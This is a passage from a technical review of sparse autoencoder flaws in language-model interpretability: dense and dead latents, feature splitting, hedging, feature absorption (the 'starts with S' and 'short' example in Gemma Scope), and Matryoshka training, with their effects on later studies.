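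In a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why the usual loss allows dense latents. Averaged over many tokens, the L0 penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. One latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1 percent. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than those 500 do, training will favour it.

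Their remedy is to add a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to the factor λ, the penalty can be written as

Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

where pᵢ is the firing frequency of latent i and p₀ is the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With p₀ = 0.1, the latent that fires on half of all tokens now costs 3.0, and the 500 rare latents together cost about 0.5.

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with 131,000 latents at layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. It largely removed the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution about the same, but reconstruction was slightly worse for a given L0. Average interpretability scores showed no clear pattern when every latent counted equally. When latents were weighted by how often they fire, the SAEs trained with the penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs.

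McDougall and colleagues added a version of this penalty to Gemma Scope 2. They report that an aggressive setting removed every latent in the residual-stream SAEs that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. The 10 percent figure applies to text like the Gemma 3 pretraining data, so a latent for Python code could still fire on most tokens of a Python file.

### Defects or dense features?

The penalty is an improvement only if dense latents are defects. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them reflect signals that the language model uses on most tokens. In their main experiment, they trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned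 by an equal number of non-dense latents, the dense ones came back. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma Scope and in their own TopK SAEs, including one for GPT-2. In Gemma Scope, they found that some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or document, and some respond to nouns, verbs and other content words. At layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress words that begin with a particular letter. Removing the direction of one pair changed how uncertain the model was about the next token.

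Other dense latents seem to change their meaning with the text. At layer 12, latents 7541 and 2009 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with each latent and had a second model judge which latent's examples the output resembled. The second model rated about 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 71 percent when they came from other documents. If the meaning of these latents does change with the text, no fixed label on Neuronpedia can describe them well.

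The retraining experiment is good evidence that something in the activations produces dense latents, but it doesn't show that each dense latent matches one feature. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The latents may also span the right region without lining up with the model's own directions. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, supports this possibility. It found that the region as a whole was robust to the random seed but the individual dense latents were not. A dense signal can therefore come from the language model even if the particular latents that represent it are specific to one trained autoencoder.

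A reader raised a related objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that proposes the penalty. If the dense latents together describe a region that the model uses all the time, splitting them into rarer latents could move the dictionary further from the model's features while improving its interpretability scores. A reply from the post's team agreed that this was plausible. Smith and colleagues had also warned that the penalty might only divide a dense latent into several equally obscure ones. The penalty formula favors such splitting. With p₀ = 0.1, replacing a latent that fires on half of all tokens with ten that each fire on a different 5 percent lowers the total penalty from 3.0 to 0.75, even though the ten cover the same number of tokens.

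Rajamanoharan is an author of the post, the paper by Sun and colleagues, and Gemma Scope 2, so the dispute does not divide the field into two camps. In Gemma Scope 2, a dense signal may be spread over several latents below the 10 percent limit, or it may be in the reconstruction error. Nobody seems to have published a test of which is the case. Dense latents are absent from Gemma Scope 2 because of its training recipe, so without such a test, their absence can't settle what Gemma 3 represents.

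### How these latents affect later studies

Dead latents can distort any claim about the share of latents that have some property. Suppose two models each have a dictionary in which 3 percent of the live latents respond to code, but 5 percent of all latents are dead in the first dictionary and 30 percent in the second. Dividing by the full width gives 2.85 and 2.1 percent, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first model represents more code. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by counting only live latents when it reports how many reappear across a whole dictionary.

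Dense latents cause the opposite problem, because they are few but account for many firings. The figures from Sun and colleagues imply about 105 dense latents at layer 25, or 0.6 percent of that dictionary. Together they must account for at least 10 firings on an average token. Most latents could therefore be interpretable while a large part of each reconstruction comes from latents that nobody can explain.

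Dead latents could also make two SAEs look more alike than they are. The Gemma Scope SAEs reportedly share one random seed, so a latent that died early in two SAEs of the same shape should point in nearly the same direction in both. A comparison by direction would count it as a match. Checking this possibility would require removing dead latents before matching.

Random latents are a common baseline for steering and ablation, but many of them may do nothing during the test. A latent that fires at the average rate for a narrower Llama Scope dictionary has about a 74 percent chance of not firing at all in a 200-token prompt. Setting such a latent to zero has no effect, which makes the latent under study look more important than it is. Sun and colleagues' test of model uncertainty compared dense latents with 50 random ones, of which probably at most one was dense. Other dense latents would have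 been a stricter control. Matching controls by firing frequency fixes the problem without changing the dictionary, so the problem is a mistake in the study's design and not strictly an inherited flaw.

Dense latents can also take up places in a ranking of active latents. If 20 latents each fire on half of all tokens, they fill on average 10 places in a list of 50, whatever the text is about. Some researchers filter by frequency to prevent this. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents, uses 205 latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and excludes any that fire on more than 2 percent or less than 0.001 percent of tokens (one in 100,000). The filter makes the results easier to interpret, but they don't cover latents that track position or very rare topics.

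A frequency filter doesn't catch every latent that distorts a ranking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose when each was set to zero. In five of its ten models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another training run. This happened because a single direction carried most of the variance in the activations, and each run reconstructed that direction from a different group of latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, these latents fired almost only on the first token of a document. With documents of 1,024 tokens, such a latent fires on about 0.1 percent of tokens, so it passes any ordinary frequency filter.

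That experiment used newly trained SAEs, so it does not show that the big suites have the same problem. Llama Scope left the first token out of its training data, which may have prevented the problem there. In the SAEs trained on the two Gemma 2 models, 87 and 92 percent of the top 50 latents had a match.

The most serious error is to conclude that a language model lacks a feature because no latent for it appeared. If the concept is rare, the researcher can look for a latent using text from the relevant domain. But if the concept is dense, the release may have removed its latent. For example, Gemma Scope 2 may have no single latent that tracks position, even if Gemma 3 tracks position on every token. More text would not reveal a missing latent, so the researcher would need a linear probe to check whether the model tracks position.

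## Feature splitting and the choice of dictionary size

One latent in a release's narrow dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recounts a standard example, a latent for base64, which is a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, this latent split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

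A latent that exists only in the wide dictionary may come from a split, but it may also represent a feature that the narrow dictionary missed or combine two features that the narrow dictionary kept apart. Suppose a language model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A wide dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. This would lower Gemma Scope's loss by λ on every such token without reducing accuracy, but it would leave the dictionary without a latent for blue.

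A latent from a simple split resembles one latent in the narrow dictionary, whereas a composed latent resembles two or more. The latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles are composed, but they look like three fragments of a split when compared only with the "blue" latent.

The Brexit latent in Llama Scope shows how hard these cases can be to tell apart. He and colleagues call it a new feature, but Brexit is a historical movement, so the latent could equally be a fragment of the narrower dictionary's general latent for historical movements. They found it by starting from a latent for events harmful to humanity and collecting the latents with the most similar directions. Every pair of latents in that cluster had a cosine similarity of at least 0.28, so the Brexit latent is clearly related to its neighbours in the narrower dictionary. But the similarity and the label don't show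 whether the narrower dictionary already captured what the model represents about Brexit. A researcher could test this by adding the Brexit latent to the narrower dictionary and measuring whether reconstruction improves on Brexit passages.

### Counting splits with a probe

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) measured splitting in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words, which are easy to label correctly. In the layer 0 dictionary with 16K latents and an L0 of 105, two latents align with a linear probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case l, and latent 7657 on those that start with a capital L.

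Their test for a split uses k-sparse probes and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected):

1. Give the model prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, and record the SAE's latents at that word.
2. Train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and rank the latents by the size of their weights.
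3. Train an ordinary probe on the top latent alone and measure its F1 on words held out from training.
4. Repeat with the top two latents, then the top three, and so on up to 15.
5. Count a split wherever adding one latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

Adding the second latent clearly raises F1 for L but leaves it roughly constant for N, where the first latent alone performs nearly as well as both. Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold by inspection, after seeing F1 rise by 0.05 to 0.1 in cases like L.

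The threshold determines how large a fragment must be to count. Suppose two latents never fire wrongly and together cover every case. F1 with the first alone is then 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of cases it covers, so a rise of 0.03 from adding the second means that the second covers about 6 percent of cases. A latent for a single word would cover far less, although such latents can leave unexplained gaps in where a general latent fires, a problem called feature absorption.

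Across all the 16K and 65K residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, first letters had more splits on average when L0 was lower. Two dictionaries of the same width can therefore divide the same concept differently. First letters are an unusual set of concepts, though, and topics or writing styles could split at quite different rates.

### Why sparse dictionaries split concepts

Two theoretical papers trace splitting to the training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies of concepts. If so, a researcher who sees "base64" break into three latents can't conclude that the language model lacks the general concept. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) considers features that occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction. It shows that accurate reconstruction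 requires splitting such a feature when fewer latents can fire together than the feature has dimensions.

For example, suppose a feature can take any value on a circle of radius 1. If only one latent may fire at a time, keeping the squared error below 0.01 everywhere on the circle takes 32 latents with evenly spaced directions. If two may fire together, three latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. The language model has one feature in both cases, so the number of latents depends on the sparsity limit and the permitted error, even though all 32 might get sensible labels.

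A weak sparsity penalty may also cause splitting. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer. With a moderate penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With the weakest penalty, it kept growing, which the paper attributes to splitting.

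This seems to conflict with the Gemma Scope result, where sparser dictionaries split more. But one experiment counts features over a whole dictionary, while the other counts latents per letter. Results from toy networks are also weak evidence about language models. The paper concludes that absolute counts vary with the dictionary's settings, but that comparisons between networks under identical settings are still meaningful.

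### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

To study feature splitting, Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of six widths, each double the last, from 2^14 (about 16,000) to 2^19 (about 524,000), for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They used the same sparsity coefficients λ at every width. The set excludes their dictionaries with a million latents because those used a different range of λ. Comparisons within the set do not isolate the effect of width perfectly, since the narrowest dictionaries had half as much training text as the others, and equal values of λ need not give equal L0.

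Lieberum and colleagues worried that the sparsity penalty might lead wide dictionaries to use their extra latents for frequent combinations of known features instead of for new features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed SAE stitching, a method that can distinguish these two kinds of latents.

The comparison of two Gemma Scope widths described earlier used this method, which adds latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. A latent that lowers the reconstruction error when added is "novel". One that raises the error is a "reconstruction latent", which duplicates information already in the narrower dictionary and so replaces its counterparts there. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues classify latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they count a latent as novel if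 its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary is below 0.7.

They applied this to eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 (43 percent) had no close match in the narrowest, and adding them to it cut its squared error by almost 10 percent. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The narrowest dictionary's error averaged 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 on the rest. The second-narrowest dictionary's error averaged 2.52 and 2.23, a gap half as large.

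The difference in width probably explains most of the 43 percent. Different seeds could also produce unmatched latents, but when Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, only 6 percent of latents lacked a close match.

Swapping reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, as expected if wide dictionaries use more specific latents to represent the same information more sparsely. Some of these latents came from simple splits, while others closely resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary, which suggested that they were compositions of those latents.

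### Breaking latents into smaller parts

To test for composition, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first instead of on activations. The meta-SAE expresses each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". For the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, they used a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each latent.

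The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct description of that latent from five options for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

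That score is good evidence that the parts are related to the latent they make up, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong options came from random latents. It is easier to tell an Einstein latent from one for punctuation than from one for Niels Bohr. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions, so the decompositions miss nearly half of what distinguishes the latents from one another. The missing part of an "Einstein" latent may include information specific to Einstein.

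The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest counterpart from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is more direct evidence that latents in wide dictionaries are partly built from latents in narrow ones.

### Whether any width is the right one

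Leask and colleagues argue that no single SAE width provides canonical units of a language model's computation, although researchers had hoped that a sufficiently large SAE would find its true units. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that they don't break down into smaller parts. They argue that narrow dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of wide ones are often not atomic.

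This argument holds only if the two problems overlap. If dictionaries became complete before they started to compose features, the right width would be the one at which they became complete. The GPT-2 results suggest an overlap, because the dictionary with 49,152 latents already contains some that can be decomposed, yet doubling its width still lowers the squared error from 1.21 to 1.14. But the improvement could come from splitting features into finer fragments, so it doesn't prove that the smaller dictionary lacked features.

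The meta-SAE results also leave open what the true units are. Leask and colleagues chose the number of meta-latents, just as researchers choose the width of an ordinary SAE, so there is no special reason to treat "scientist" as atomic. They acknowledge that they identify neither the canonical units nor the best width for a given task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

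Choosing a narrow dictionary to avoid splitting can make latents mix correlated features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an SAE has too few latents, because representing two features imperfectly can give a lower error than representing one perfectly. In a toy SAE with one latent and two features, where the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent pointed mostly along the first but included about a quarter as much of the second.

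To measure this "hedging", they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at widths from 128 to 65,536, then added 64 latents to each and continued training. Any old latents that contained parts of other features should lose those parts once the new latents could represent those features. Hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below, but it did not reach zero at any width. These SAEs were newly trained, so the results do not measure hedging in any Gemma Scope SAE.

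Nested training, which Gemma Scope 2 uses, only partly addresses both problems. It makes the first latents in a dictionary reconstruct activations without the rest, which tends to keep them general. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) found that nested SAEs separate concepts better than other kinds and that this advantage grows with width. But the inner part of a nested dictionary is a narrow SAE, and *Feature Hedging* finds that it hedges more.

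Chanin and colleagues, in their work on first letters, say that a clean split is not necessarily a problem, because the parts are still easy to identify and a study may benefit from having either one "starts with L" latent or two. This is persuasive when a researcher has labels and looks for all the parts, but someone who searches Neuronpedia's descriptions and stops at the first good match could easily find only one of them. A split can also leave the dictionary without a latent for the general category. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation, even though punctuation may be the category that the language model uses.

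Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Their results show why a fixed rule would fail. When they used a single GPT-2 latent to classify texts, the effect of width differed between the eight datasets. In a test of how well they could remove one concept without affecting others, scores tended to fall as width increased, but not steadily. Trying several widths gives researchers more chances to find a favourable result, however, so they should report the results for every width they tried.

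### How width affects later studies

The way a dictionary divides a concept is usually a recipe flaw by the swap test, since it changes with width or sparsity. Using more text won't merge two latents in a released file. How the split affects a study depends on what the researcher does with the latents.

The number of features found for a concept reflects the dictionary at least as much as the model. With the layer 0 dictionary, a researcher might count two features in Gemma 2 for words that start with L, but only one with a dictionary that does not split the feature. Comparing concepts within the same dictionary is safer, but it can still mislead because a dictionary may split one concept more than another.

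Removing a concept is harder when a dictionary splits it. If a researcher sets latent 7112 to zero to remove "starts with L", words with a capital L are unaffected, and the concept may seem less important to the model than it is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that zeroing latents fully removes a concept only if the researcher has found every latent that represents it. Steering can change the model's behaviour with only a few key latents, so a successful steering experiment doesn't show that the researcher has found all the latents that represent the concept.

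Dictionary size can also change the size of a circuit, a map of how features at different layers affect one another. A chain of five concepts has five nodes and four links. If each concept splits into three latents, the same chain has 15 nodes and up to 36 links. A researcher might mistake the larger circuit for a more complicated mechanism, even though the language model's computation hasn't changed.

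Studies that match features between models have a similar problem. If one model's dictionary has 16,384 latents and the other's has 32,768, a one-to-one matching leaves at least half of the wider dictionary unmatched, even if the two models represent the same concepts.

Width can complicate a result, as in a published comparison of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how many latents promote a coherent group of next tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". On average, 24.0 percent of latents did so in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 percent in Gemma 2 9B, with higher rates in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50 percent at the end. Liu and Deng attribute the different patterns to the models' designs, since Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read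 and predict tokens, while Llama uses two.

The dictionaries also differ in width, with 16,384 latents for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. This could affect the rates, because a wider dictionary may split one latent into several that pass or fail the test separately. It is less of a problem for Liu and Deng's main claim, which concerns how the rate changes between layers, because each model's dictionaries have the same width at every layer. Splitting could still vary with depth, though, and affect that pattern. Existing dictionaries would allow a better-matched comparison, since Gemma Scope has ones with about 131,000 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 9B, and Llama Scope's wider dictionaries are the same size. If the two models' rates still differed in the same way, width could not be the reason.

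## Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a latent seems to cover a whole concept but does not fire on some cases, because a more specific latent fires there and carries the general concept's direction along with its own. Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem, found a latent for "starts with S" that does not fire on the word "short". Absorption is harder to notice than a concept split between latents. When a dictionary splits "starts with L" into a lower-case latent and a capital latent, the passages where each fires show that it covers only part of the concept.

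A researcher who reads the passages where the latent fires will see only words that start with S, not the words starting with S that it misses. These exceptions also don't follow a rule a person would guess, such as capitalization.

### Why training for sparsity produces absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem with artificial data. They represented four features as perpendicular unit vectors, and each input was the sum of the vectors for the features present. One feature, the parent, occurred in 25 percent of inputs, and the other three in 5 percent each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one latent per feature.

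They then made one of the rarer features a child of the parent. It still occurred in 5 percent of inputs, but only with the parent, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The SAE again learned the two unrelated features correctly. But the child's latent now had the sum of the child's and the parent's directions, and the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent.

| Input | Share of inputs | Latents that fire without absorption | Latents that fire with absorption |
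|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent's | Parent's |
| Parent and child | 5% | Parent's and child's | Child's |
| Neither | 75% | None | None |
| **Expected L0 of the two latents** | | **0.30** | **0.25** |

Both solutions reconstruct the parent and child exactly. Gemma Scope's loss adds λ for each latent that fires, so absorption lowers the average loss by 0.05λ, which favors absorption for any λ above zero. With absorption, the parent's latent fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, a recall of 80 percent.

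Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can also lower the L1 penalty of early ReLU SAEs, the sum of the latents' strengths. Let p be the parent's direction, c the child's, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

Parent's latent: encoder p − δc, decoder direction p

Child's latent: encoder c, decoder direction c + δp

When both features are present, the activation is p + c. The parent's latent has strength 1 − δ and the child's has strength 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c, which is exact for every δ. The strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the expected penalty is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls steadily from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. An exact L0 penalty would fall only at δ = 1, because both latents fire until then.

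The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer without a penalty, whereas SAE trainers often fix the length of every direction. With a fixed length of 1, the child's latent needs a strength of √2 at full absorption, and the total strength for an input with both features falls from 2 to about 1.41. Absorption still lowers the total, but by less than in the proof. The proof also compares only solutions of this one form, so it doesn't show that training must end in full absorption. The evidence that training reaches such solutions comes from the trained SAEs.

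In a TopK SAE, absorption allows another latent to be active. Chanin and colleagues tested a variant, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. They set the limit at 2 and used 12 features. The parent occurred in 40 percent of inputs, the child in 60 percent of those, and the other ten features in 15 percent each. Inputs therefore contained 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the limit. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit, and the trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

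Features in a language model vary in strength, and few hierarchies are perfect. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, they found partial absorption, in which the parent's latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It fired at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone, at 0.22 when the child was also present, and not at all when the child was present and the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another experiment, the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, and the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. A strong correlation between two features can therefore be enough to cause partial absorption.

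### The word "short" in Gemma Scope

The "starts with S" example comes from the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16K latents and an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. Latent 6510 detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the raw activations classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

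The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this component by setting each active latent to zero in turn. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that nothing else changed, then measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

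Another possible explanation is that latent 1085 also carries other information about "short", which the model may need to identify the word it has to spell. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the ablation, so that zeroing the latent left that component in place and removed only the rest. The effect disappeared, which is strong evidence that removing the S component had caused it.

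The probe finds the S direction in the activation for "short" as it does for other S words, but the SAE assigns that direction to a different latent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gemma 2 stores the first letter of "short" in an unusual way.

### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measurement with four steps for each letter:

1. Use k-sparse probes to find the letter's main latents, including all the parts of a split.
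2. Collect the words on which none of the main latents fires but the linear probe is correct.
3. Estimate the effect of setting each latent to zero on each of those words, using a gradient method that is faster than separate ablations.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

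The rate is then

absorption rate = absorptions / true positives of the linear probe

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, and the main latent fires on 850 of them. If 60 of the 150 missed words pass the fourth step, the absorption rate is 6 percent, even though the latent misses 15 percent of the words. The other 90 misses may have a different cause, or they may be absorptions that fail the test because it is too strict.

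Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They say that any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any gap in effect between 0.5 and 3.0, should work about equally well. The boundary between splitting and absorption is less clear, because the two flaws differ partly in degree. The threshold for a split is roughly 6 percent of a letter's words, so a latent covering 8 percent of the S words would count as part of a split, while one covering 4 percent could count as an absorbing latent.

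The measurement works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, attention moves information about the first letter from the word's own token to the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Changing the word's token after that has almost no effect on the answer, so step 4 finds nothing. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in later layers. They also think their rate is probably too low in the layers it covers, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing direction.

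Karvonen and colleagues revised the metric for their benchmark, SAEBench, to include these cases. Instead of removing latents, they measure how much each one contributes along the probe's direction. On a word that the probe classifies correctly, let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A that of the other latents that contribute positively. If M is smaller than the activation's own extent along the probe's direction, the score is

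absorption score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the word's score is zero. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. For example, if the main latent contributes 6 units of the S direction and other latents contribute 4, the word's score is 0.4. The original metric would count no absorption here, because the main latent fires.

The revised metric works at every layer, but it may overcount absorption because Karvonen and colleagues set its thresholds to include any latent with a positive contribution, however small. Directions in a dictionary are not exactly perpendicular, so some latents will overlap slightly with the probe by chance. A moderate score could therefore come from one latent that has taken over a word or from many latents that each contribute very little.

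### Which dictionaries have more absorption

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, most of them Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 16K and 65K latents. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern across layers but varied widely between letters. They also found absorption in SAEs they had trained on the first eight layers of two other small models. Those for Qwen2 0.5B used an L1 penalty, and those for Llama 3.2 1B used either an L1 penalty or TopK.

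Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption also got worse with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This makes sense, since "short" can absorb "starts with S" only if the dictionary has a latent for "short", and wider dictionaries have more latents for single words. In the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves, a higher L0 reduced absorption.

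The amount of absorption therefore depends on the recipe, but some absorption has appeared with every recipe tried so far, so it is the main candidate for a method flaw. However, nearly all the measurements use first letters, which are unusually prone to absorption because every word has exactly one and many words have their own latent. Other concepts could have much lower rates. Which words a dictionary absorbs may also depend on the seed, so a second file could have the same absorption rate but gaps on different words.

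In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) give scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They were studying model compression, so they ran the dictionaries on a copy of the model with half the weights in its attention and MLP blocks removed. Scores for the intact model may differ. They also trained new dictionaries on the compressed model for comparison.

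| Dictionary | Site | Average share absorbed | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Residual stream | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| Gemma Scope | MLP output | 0.345 | 0.041 |
| Newly trained | Residual stream | 0.355 | 0.001 |
| Newly trained | MLP output | 0.409 | 0.001 |

Higher scores mean more absorption under the paper's definitions, although one caption describes higher scores as better. The two scores are almost equal for the released residual-stream dictionary, which suggests that most of its absorption is full, as with "short". The scores varied between letters by about as much as their average, so a user can't assume that any particular letter loses about 10 percent of its words.

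The newly trained residual-stream dictionary scores more than three times worse on the first metric and about a hundred times better on the second. This could happen if many of its latents each carry a little of a letter's direction but none carries all of it. A claim that one dictionary has less absorption than another therefore means little without the name of the metric.

### Matryoshka training

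The most widely used remedy changes what the SAE has to reconstruct. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, divides its latents into nested groups: the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. Martin-Linares and Ling describe the loss as a sum of reconstruction errors, one for each group:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and the sum runs over the group sizes. Training also uses the usual sparsity penalty or TopK limit. Because the first group has to reconstruct the input without the later latents, its latents tend to stay general.

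The toy parent and child show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only the parent's latent and the second also contains the child's. On an input with both features, the first group's squared error is 1 if the parent's latent fires, since only the child is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error on these inputs and saves only λ, so it lowers the loss only when λ is above 1, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so at any λ above zero. But this protection depends on a group boundary between the two latents. If both are in the first group, absorption adds no error.

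In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores of the seven kinds tested on Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40 percent over other designs on metrics that include absorption. As the number of latents grew from 4K to 65K, absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but clearly in the rest. The advantage was greatest at an L0 between 40 and 200, and above that range Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others.

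Despite these gains, Matryoshka SAEs preserved the model's predictions less well than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs at an L0 below 100. They also take more computation to train, because training computes several reconstructions of each activation. Their small first groups are also prone to hedging.

Matryoshka training doesn't remove absorption completely either. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a series of Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. They ended with 197 latents and built new SAEs around them. The new SAEs showed less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, which means the ordinary ones still had some. At the lowest L0 values, however, the new SAEs scored much worse on automated tests of how well a language model can describe their latents.

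*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that the suite uses Matryoshka training to reduce absorption and cites earlier evidence for this, but it includes no absorption scores for the new dictionaries. The SAEBench results are only indirect evidence about these dictionaries because Karvonen and colleagues combined Matryoshka training with BatchTopK, whereas Gemma Scope 2 combines it with JumpReLU and a penalty on latents that fire often.

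That frequency penalty could partly undo the benefit. In the toy case, absorption reduces the parent latent's firing rate from 25 to 20 percent. Under Smith and colleagues' formula with p₀ = 0.1, this lowers the average penalty by 0.275λ instead of 0.05λ, so the value of λ above which absorption lowers the nested loss drops from 1 to about 0.18. The effect would be much weaker for a parent that fires on 1 percent of tokens, and Gemma Scope 2 may use a different p₀. But users who need a latent for a very common concept shouldn't assume that the new suite has solved the problem.

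### Detectors, ablations and circuits

A study that uses latent 6510 to count words starting with S will miss "short" wherever the latent behaves as it did in the experiment. More text will not average out the error, because the misses are concentrated in particular words. In a comparison of two collections of articles, the study would undercount the S words in one about short selling. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about detectors for bias or deceptive behaviour, where a user needs to know that the latent covers every case.

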